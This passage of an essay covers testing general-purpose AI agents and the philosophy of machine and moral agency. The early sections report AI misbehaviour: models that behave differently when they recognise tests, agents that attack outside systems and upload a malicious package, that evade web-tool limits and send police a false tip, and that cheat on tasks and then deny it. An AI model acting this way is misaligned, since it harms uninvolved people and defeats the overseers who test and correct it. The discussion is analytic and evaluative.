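Suppose a model attacks in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure an attack rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate that matters. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.5% more precisely. Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack have the same weakness. The 3/n rule puts its attack rate below about 1%, but only for scenarios like these and only if it behaves the same way outside tests. (Even that is generous, because the 300 runs repeat 100 scenarios three times.)

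A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is, because it might attack a target it believes is simulated but leave a real one alone. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate the danger.

But it would be risky to dismiss the result for that reason. Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI found models suggesting they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

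### Incidents and cheating rates

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

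In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some involving American government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

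Cases like these show what agents can do when nobody intends it, but measuring how often it happens also requires counting the comparable tasks that went well. Tests can do this for cheating, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve a task's goal. All five models in its 2026 cybersecurity tests cheated at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Many of the models did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards.

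### Teams of agents

Agents can each pass their own tests and still fail as a team. For example, if one agent writes code, another reviews it, and each leaves the security checks to the other, the code is released without them. Psychologists call a similar effect in groups of people diffusion of responsibility, where each person does less because others might act. Engineers therefore have to test the team as well as each agent, and retest the team when they change how the agents divide the work.

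### Which methods carry over

Hazard analysis carries over well because it starts from what a system could do and does not require understanding how the model works. Before UK AISI's test, an analyst could have asked what an agent with an open internet connection might do if it found no way into the simulated network. The analyst could have recognised that it might attack someone outside, without foreseeing the fake identities. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough, so analysts have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

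Restricted permissions also work for general-purpose agents, and they restore something like an operating domain. If a payment system caps the refunds an agent can issue at £50 each and £1,000 a day, the company cannot lose more than £1,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model does. AISI is now building finer controls on internet access into its simulated networks. Such limits make agents less useful, and they work better for money than for email, where a single message can do serious damage.

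Incident reporting works much as it does in aviation, if developers can find the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access. It discovered a fourth only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

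Test statistics are only weak evidence of how a general-purpose agent will behave in use, because the model may recognise the test and the next version may behave differently. Tests are still good at finding faults, and an attack rate of 60% warrants action even without a precise confidence interval. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* proposes testing more systematically, by using the specification to derive a finite set of categories of situation and then looking for categories that testers have neglected. This could expose many failures to follow instructions, but it does not deal with a model that strategically defeats the testing.

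Engineers mostly cannot prove how an agent will behave. Even the best verification tools fail to settle many questions about some small image networks, and frontier language models are vastly larger. Much faster tools would not be enough, because nobody knows how to write "does not harm an uninvolved person" as a mathematical condition on text. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of the ordinary software around the model, for example that the payment system will reject any refund above £50.

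## When does a machine count as an agent?

Companies market language models with tools as "agents". Whether these systems are agents in the same sense as people or mice is a separate question. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that AI research still has no widely accepted definition of the term.

Three machines help show where the definitions differ. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 20°C. A driverless car takes a passenger across a city. A language-model agent receives a request to book a trip within a budget, then searches the web, compares prices and pays.

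### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers usually start with the difference between doing something and having something happen to you. A man acts when he reaches for a cup because he wants coffee and believes the cup contains some, but not when someone bumps his elbow and his hand knocks the cup over. On the standard view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes it, an agent is a being that can act, and the agent's mental states make an action intentional by causing it. The encyclopedia's entry on action calls this causal account possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

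The thermostat fails this test unless the bending of its metal strip counts as a belief about the temperature. The car is a harder case because it keeps an estimate of where a cyclist is and a plan for passing her, which together cause it to turn the wheel. The estimate counts as a belief if a belief is any internal state that tracks the world and guides behaviour, but probably not if beliefs require consciousness.

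The language-model agent may write "I need a cheaper flight" before it looks for one, which resembles stating an intention. But a model's text is not always a good guide to its actions. In UK AISI's replays of the July 2026 attack, Mythos 5 could write that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. Under the standard view, it therefore remains undecided whether the car and the language-model agent count as agents until philosophers agree on what a belief or an intention is.

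*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) gives a quicker argument that none of the three machines is an agent. It says they are tools because people set their purposes and any randomness in their behaviour comes from choices that developers made. But an employee who books a trip for her boss is also pursuing a goal that someone else set, and she is plainly an agent. The paper adds that manufacturers modify a system that fails to serve its purpose. This shows who is in charge of the system, but it doesn't show that the system lacks agency, since people also retrain dogs, which are agents.

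The standard view may be too narrow even for people. Some philosophers count catching a falling glass by reflex as an exercise of agency, even though the person has not first formed an intention. Several other accounts define agency without reference to mental states.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how best to predict a system's behaviour rather than what is inside the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three options. An observer can work from the system's physics (the physical stance), work from what its makers built it to do (the design stance), or treat it as having beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). On Dennett's account, an agent is simply any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well.

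All three stances work for a thermostat, but saying that it "wants" the room at 20°C and "thinks" the room is too cold adds nothing to knowing what a thermostat is for. The intentional stance is more useful for the car, because a pedestrian who expects it to stop because it has "seen" her can predict its behaviour without knowing anything about its software. For the language-model agent there is often no good alternative, since nobody can work out its next step from billions of fitted numbers. Treating it as trying to find a cheap flight at least lets us predict that it will try a second website if the first one fails.

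An observer can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock does exactly what an agent trying to stop the water would do, so an account of agency that looks only at actual behaviour needs another reason to exclude the rock.

### Goals of its own

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions for agency. An agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of what happens between it and its environment, and regulate that activity according to norms. They think even a very simple proto-cell can meet all three. A cell builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and some circumstances are good or bad for the cell itself because they help or prevent its survival.

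A strict reading of these conditions excludes all three machines. A factory made the thermostat's casing, and 20°C is comfortable only for the people in the room. The car moves under its own power but does not build or repair itself, and it loses nothing if it never arrives. It is not even clear where the language-model agent ends, since it could be the model, the model with its tools and memory files, or one running copy among thousands.

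Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions do not include being alive, so a machine that maintained itself might meet them. But Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency to the kind of self-maintaining organisation found in protocells, and few machines are organised this way.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use nearly the same conditions but reach the opposite verdict. They define individuality as being distinct from the environment, and they allow norms to be goals that people assign. They add adaptability, which they take from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, and conclude that AI built on large models arguably shows the highest level of agency so far. The disagreement is mostly about whether an agent's goals have to be its own, which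 testing a language model's performance would not settle.

### Agency as a profile

Other researchers describe agency along several dimensions instead of looking for a yes-or-no answer. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, suggests this approach because people have introduced the concept for different purposes. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning, and acting for reasons.

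Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* scores systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity depends on how many subgoals it has to balance and sequence. Generality depends on how many kinds of task it can do. None of these dimensions requires human-like mental states. In the table, the thermostat's scores are estimates based on the paper's definitions, and the other scores come from the paper.

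| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat (estimate) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The car is more autonomous and can do more physical damage, while the language-model agent can do more kinds of tasks. The agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is several generations old, so a current agent might well score higher. The thermostat ties with Claude on efficacy because the scale gives a small effect on the physical world the same score as a larger effect that passes through people. The scores are rough guides, and adding them up makes little sense. They also describe a particular deployment, since the same model would score lower on efficacy without its tools.

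A profile is useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system, but it doesn't entirely avoid the question of whether the system is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something with no goal is not an agent. Giving the thermostat even a 1 for goal complexity assumes that keeping the room at 20°C is the thermostat's goal as well as its owner's.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues propose an experimental test. In their account, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes the test, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not pass, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

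Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

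going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If there is cheese to the right, a mouse that is after it should go right. A clockwork mouse that can only turn right would do the same, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them.

Suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and runs the maze many times. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, as going right did before. The real mouse learns to go left while the clockwork one keeps going right, which shows that the real mouse is the agent. Changing the ice can also reveal this. If the cheese is usually on the right again and p is cut to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way, so its best choice is to set off to the left and slide into the cheese.

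The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter secretly moved the cheese for a single run, the real mouse would go right as usual, just like the clockwork one. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish intervening on a single outcome from intervening on the mechanism that produces outcomes, which the mouse can discover and adapt to.

Further interventions show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. If it still turns towards where the cheese usually is, the turn is a reflex, because turning no longer gets it anything. Or suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that identifies a system's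 decisions and goals from experimental data. They prove that the algorithm is correct under strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

### Applying the causal test to the three machines

If someone replaced the thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would turn the cooler on when the room was cold, make the room colder, and never change its rule. It is therefore not an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished network usually does not.

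If the test includes the creation process, the agent it finds may simply be the machine's designers. A kettle's designers, for example, would also have built it differently if water boiled at 50°C. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) considers only the finished machine. It examines whether the machine's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs about a POMDP, a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see everything that matters.

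The car adapts to changes that its designers prepared it for, and perhaps to few others. If the road became slippery and the car could measure its wheels slipping, it would brake earlier. But if someone reversed its steering, a driving network with fixed weights might steer the wrong way until engineers retrained it.

A language-model agent may pass the test more easily, even though its weights are also fixed, because someone can describe the change to it. If its user explains that the "archive" button now deletes messages and the "delete" button archives them, a capable model will switch which one it uses. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test for the same reason.

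The test can also show which consequences do not affect a system's choices. In the replays of the July 2026 attack, evidence that the target was a real outsider did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. At least in that scenario, harm to the maintainer does not seem to have influenced what the model did.

### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They take four conditions for agency, based largely on those of Barandiaran and his co-authors, and argue that each involves a choice.

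Whether a machine counts as an agent depends partly on where we draw the line between the agent and its surroundings. When a person feels their way with a stick, for example, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings. It also depends on what we count as the source of an action. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds agents only relative to the variables an investigator includes in the causal model.

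Goals are the hardest condition to define precisely. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of doing just that, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematically, a goal that assigns zero value to every outcome makes every action equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with it.

Deciding whether a machine adapts also involves choosing what kind of change counts. A car that always follows the rule "brake earlier on wet roads" changes its braking when it rains but never changes its rule. It has adapted if a change in behavior is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

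Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. But many ordinary measurements depend on a frame without being matters of opinion. If a train is travelling at 100 mph, a passenger walking forward might move at 3 mph relative to the train and 103 mph relative to the ground, and anyone who chooses the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, two investigators might disagree about whether to call the thermostat an agent, but they should agree that it would keep the cooler running in a cold room.

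The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues offer none for agency and describe their argument as purely philosophical. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. By that standard, there is no reason to attribute a goal to the rock, because gravity predicts its path just as well.

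The purpose of an inquiry can also favour one boundary over another. A developer who wants to know how often a model cheats might treat each run as a separate agent. Someone investigating the July 2026 incident would need a wider boundary, because one agent left messages on GitHub that later agents found and used. Agency is therefore relative to a purpose, but not arbitrary. A verdict reached for one purpose, such as prediction, may be useless for another, such as assigning blame.

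### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have tried to replace some of these arguments with measurements, either of a system's outward behaviour or of its internal workings. A symposium organised by IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, addressed whether good enough outward behaviour can establish agency or whether researchers also have to look inside the system.

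Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied behaviour. They wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is, so they defined goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower using two blocks from a set of up to five. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of about 10%. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model would average 17 cm if it used its measuring skill fully, but it averages 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75. The researchers estimated what full use would achieve by testing each skill separately.

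In a test in the spring of 2025, all eight models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took only one per block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable. The score also differs from skill. GPT-4o was excellent at stacking blocks when that was its only task, but it did no better than other models when it had to both plan and build, so its score was lower. These models are now old, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because they kept inventing the results of their own actions. A low score might also mean that a model was pursuing another goal, such as giving the short answers it had learned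 to give in training.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, as it found its way to a goal square on grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance. It succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs when there was no door to open, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

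A model may make a wrong move because it has a wrong belief about the map. To check this, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The figure ranged from 88% on fairly open grids to 37% in mazes. In a maze, usually only one direction in four is right, so roughly a quarter of the wrong moves would be right even on a random map, and 37% is only modest evidence that wrong beliefs explain the errors there.

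Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, possibly because the probe gave a single location for things that the model represented more vaguely. The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by editing its internal activity, but simple edits did not work reliably, so they have not shown that the model uses the map they found.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One measure they criticise, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random fits the hypothesis that it is seeking cheese as well as any other mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues' partial answer is that a system cannot be directed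 towards something it has no power to affect.

A more serious problem is how specifically to describe the goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a hacking test, "solve the challenge" and "solve the challenge without attacking outsiders" predict the same behaviour as long as a permitted route works. The predictions differ only when that route is blocked, as it seemed to be in some of UK AISI's runs. This ambiguity is a good reason to experiment on a system instead of only watching it, but it does not show that measurement is hopeless.

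Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure "empowerment", or how much a system's choice of action can affect what it expects to observe next. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions lead to four distinguishable results, and zero if they all lead to the same result. In a simple maze, the measure separated simulated systems with zero, intermediate and high agency. It does not show what a system is trying to bring about.

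### A proposed minimum for agency

Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that every agent must meet, though meeting it would not be enough to make something an agent. They sort systems by how they process information. A Class I system has no memory and passes its input on, perhaps scaled up or down. A Class II system has a memory but a fixed rule for using it. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own activity:

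Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here I is the input, R is the response, T is the rule that turns I into R, and G is the way T changes. Only Class III systems could be agents.

In simulations of one system from each class, the thermostat responded at once and in the same way every time. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, showed memory but traced the same loop in every cycle. A memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity met the condition because its loop drifted over time.

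The results are less informative than they look. The simulated thermostat switched on and off on a fixed schedule instead of responding to its input, as a real thermostat does. Kagan and colleagues also place on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang bang" thermostats, which are much the same device, in Class II. They did not test a driverless car or a language model.

The self-adjusting memristor follows fixed equations too, so if its sensitivity counts as part of its memory, its rule never changes and it belongs in Class II. The choice of what counts as memory would also decide the class of a language-model agent, which has fixed weights but responds differently as its notes and conversation grow. Kagan and colleagues' condition therefore seems to depend on a frame, although they reject the idea that agency does.

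### What follows from calling a machine an agent

Calling a machine an agent in the causal sense helps predict its behavior. If someone cuts the wire to a thermostat's heater, the room gets cold. If someone blocks a website that a language-model agent is using, the agent may look for another way to finish its task, possibly one its user would not have allowed. A hazard analysis for a thermostat can concentrate on part failures, but one for an agent must also cover what it might do when every part works and its preferred method is blocked.

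Assurance also depends on the type of agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that highly autonomous systems may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override them, while periodic review may be enough for systems with little autonomy. Goal complexity affects how engineers can check an agent's work. They can compare a summary with one written by a person, but a long plan that trades several aims against each other is much harder to judge.

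None of this shows that a machine can deserve blame. The mouse passes the causal test, but nobody thinks it does wrong by eating the cheese. Kagan and colleagues say that even a high level of agency would not by itself give a system moral status, which they think requires conscious agency.

Some philosophers use "agent" differently. Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, argues that agency is something people ascribe, and that when they ascribe it they are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. On this view, reversing a car's steering could not establish that the car is an agent, because the question of responsibility would have to come first. In a separate paper, Tollon discusses a similar ambiguity in "autonomy", which engineers use to mean operating without much human control and moral philosophers use to mean something that can ground responsibility.

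*AI Narrative Breakdown* warns that calling machines agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and use them. That is a real risk if people assume that an agent in the causal sense is also responsible for what it does, but the causal sense doesn't justify that assumption. A dog is an agent in this sense, and its owner may still have to pay when it bites someone.

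## Can a machine be a moral agent?

A moral agent is something that can itself do right or wrong. When a dog bites a postman, most people would say that it has caused harm but not done wrong. Someone who calls a machine a moral agent might mean that it can do wrong, that it has duties, or that it can deserve blame or punishment.

Doing wrong usually means breaking a duty, so something without duties could not do wrong. Deserving blame takes more than breaking a duty. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has, on many views, wronged her patient, but she doesn't deserve blame because she had no way of knowing. A machine might always be in the nurse's position, able to do wrong but never blameworthy, or it might be like a dog, which has no duties and so can't do wrong.

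### Moral agency without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) makes the best-known case for machine moral agency, without requiring a mind or free will. Its definition of an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (its experience can change the rules it follows). It is a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil.

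Their example of adaptability is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move. After each game, the operator removes the beads Menace played if it lost, doubles them if it drew, and quadruples them if it won. This continues until Menace stops losing.

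Someone who watches a single game cannot see Menace learn, so at that level of observation it is not an agent. Someone who watches a long tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the instructions sees that Menace follows a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads, so at that level it is again not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders think the tournament view suits most modern software, because users cannot see the code. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies from the designer's point of view that a program that cannot modify the table controlling it is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. It also seems odd to let the user's view decide, because a company could then turn its program into a moral agent by keeping the code secret, and back into a tool by publishing it.

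Floridi and Sanders judge a machine's morality by whether it stays within a threshold that people choose. An email filter might count as good if it misfiles at most 1% of messages, and as evil if it misfiles more. A natural objection is that "moral" then means no more than "meets its specification". A filter that misfiles 2% of messages has failed its specification, and an engineer learns nothing more from hearing it called evil.

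Floridi and Sanders answer that the objection reduces all moral judgement to who deserves blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is a source of good, even though it is playing a game. Parents judge the behaviour of toddlers who are too young to be responsible for it. Floridi and Sanders call such sources "accountable" but not "responsible". By "accountable" they mean only that the good or evil came from that source, which is much weaker than owing somebody an explanation. They would repair, disconnect or delete a harmful program rather than punish it.

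This shows that investigators can usefully identify the source of a harm without blaming it, but not that the source did wrong. Parents correct a toddler partly because she will come to understand why she shouldn't bite, and nobody expects that of an email filter. Floridi has compared re-engineering a harmful program to raising a river's banks against floods, which people can do without calling the river a moral agent.

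### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Many philosophers think a moral agent has to feel something. Kenneth Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame. Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to people but with no experiences. Véliz argues that something that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it, and so cannot act for moral reasons.

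Himma's point about punishment could be right even if machines can do wrong, since there may be wrongdoers whom it makes no sense to punish. Véliz's argument is broader, because it would rule out moral understanding altogether. But people born unable to feel physical pain still know that it is wrong to break someone's arm. They have suffered in other ways, so their case shows only that a moral agent need not have felt the particular harm it causes. It doesn't settle whether something that has never felt anything could understand harm.

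The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes nearly the opposite view to Himma. It argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should build them to interpret and respond to human blame. Blame would then be useful as a kind of feedback, but learning from it would not by itself make a robot deserve it.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Semler distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, who can also be responsible for what they do. Together, the two kinds of agency require the ability to act intentionally, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. A machine could in principle have all three, but Semler concludes that existing systems cannot act intentionally, because they lack mental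 states, and that they have at most minimal moral competence.

Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, and philosophers can now consider the behaviour of newer models too. In UK AISI's tests, Mythos 5 was ready to attack someone it could describe as a real person, which looks like a plain failure to respond to a moral reason. Opus 5.5's restraint looks more like success. Researchers could test this by varying only the harm to the outsider, across many scenarios, and checking whether the model's choice changes with it. If it does, that would be good evidence of responsiveness, though a model might pass without understanding why the harm matters.

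### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Kant's example of a merchant shows why reasons might matter. The merchant does what duty requires by charging honest prices, but he does it because honesty is good for business. Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, places some machines between this merchant and a person who acts from duty. A chatbot that recognises a user's mental crisis and offers help is picking out what matters morally and responding to it. Misselhorn calls this functional moral agency, and thinks it brings no responsibility because the chatbot has neither consciousness nor free will. This kind of agency also depends on people to interpret what the chatbot does, so if humanity died out and the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent.

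Some critics of autonomous weapons build a stronger objection on the same distinction. They give the example of a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. Many people would object to sending him even if he obeyed the laws of war perfectly. The critics argue that a weapon that selects its own targets has a similar defect, because it cannot kill for the right reasons, however accurate it becomes.

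Unlike the soldier, though, who has a terrible motive, the weapon has no motive at all. A closer comparison is a sociopath who follows the rules without caring about them, and people are probably less uneasy about sending him than about sending the soldier. The critics' objection also depends on the weapon being enough of an agent for its reasons to matter. If it decides nothing, its lack of good reasons is no more troubling than a bullet's, and the reasons to examine are those of the people who launched it. The critics themselves accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection.

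Semler makes the broader claim that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong even when the results are accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. That seems too strong for decisions where the result matters far more than who decides. A patient waiting for a kidney would probably prefer a fair and accurate allocation program to a sincere doctor who makes more mistakes.

Deborah Johnson also denies that computers are moral agents. In Johnson's analysis, computer systems meet four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency, but not the fifth, because they do not form intentions to act, which come from an agent's freedom. Johnson still places them in the realm of morality because, unlike natural objects, they have intentionality, meaning that their behaviour is directed at something.

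### Companies, states and machines

People hold companies and states responsible without supposing that they feel guilt. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that states and other formal organisations can be moral agents, which she defines as bearers of duties. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, understand the likely results of its actions, evaluate its own reasons, and act on that reflection. Erskine concludes that today's machines lack this "reflexive autonomy". A targeting program can only look for better ways to hit its targets; it cannot debate whether a war is just and end it, as a parliament can.

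Language models are harder to classify, since they can write a criticism of their instructions and sometimes refuse to follow them. Even if training instilled the refusal, that alone does not settle whether the model is a moral agent, because upbringing instils many human scruples too.

The philosopher Christian List compares AI with groups more directly, arguing in 2021 that if organised groups can be agents fit to be held responsible, some AI systems might be too. His earlier work with Philip Pettit shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three directors of a delivery company will launch a robot only if it is both safe and legal.

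| | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on safety and legality separately and follows the results, it launches the robot, even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. The decision belongs to the company in a way that it doesn't belong to most of the board. List and Pettit consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has enough control to choose between them. None of these conditions requires the agent to be made of people.

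In practice, a company relies on people to meet the conditions for moral agency. Its directors and staff supply its moral understanding, and they can feel ashamed of what it did and change its rules. Courts can also punish the people behind a company. A fine costs its shareholders money, and directors can lose their jobs or go to prison. Fining a robot affects nobody unless its owner pays, and then the court is punishing the owner.

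Another argument against the comparison is that the designers' choice of a machine's goals amounts to covert manipulation, which would excuse a person from responsibility. Founders also choose a company's goals, but its members can question and replace them. The argument is weaker against a machine that can examine and revise its own goals. The appeal to human members is harder to answer because, although groups show that a responsible agent need not have a consciousness of its own, every responsible group we know of has conscious members.

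### Whom people blame

The public is more willing than most philosophers to hold machines responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a story based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Both groups rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

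The researchers recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. The table gives the differences in moral responsibility in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
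| AI pilot less responsible than human pilot by | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General more responsible with AI pilot by | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but its average rating was still significantly above the midpoint of the scale overall, and in the United States and Germany. In Japan it was not clearly different from the midpoint. The average for the pilot and general together did not differ significantly between versions, which is consistent with blame shifting from the pilot to the general but is limited evidence for it. With about 150 people per version, the whole study would probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation, but the sample from any one country could easily have missed it.

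Participants answered a question about causal responsibility before each question about moral responsibility, so they probably weren't just saying that EMEX2 caused the deaths. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may attribute malice or recklessness to the machine, or may treat it as having a mind without believing that it does. The story's description of EMEX2 as making its own decisions also encouraged this. People might judge a real drone differently, and a single story cannot show how they would judge a car or a medical program.

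The results do not show that machines deserve blame, because people sometimes blame things that do not deserve it. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the urge to punish someone cannot justify punishment when a robot causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

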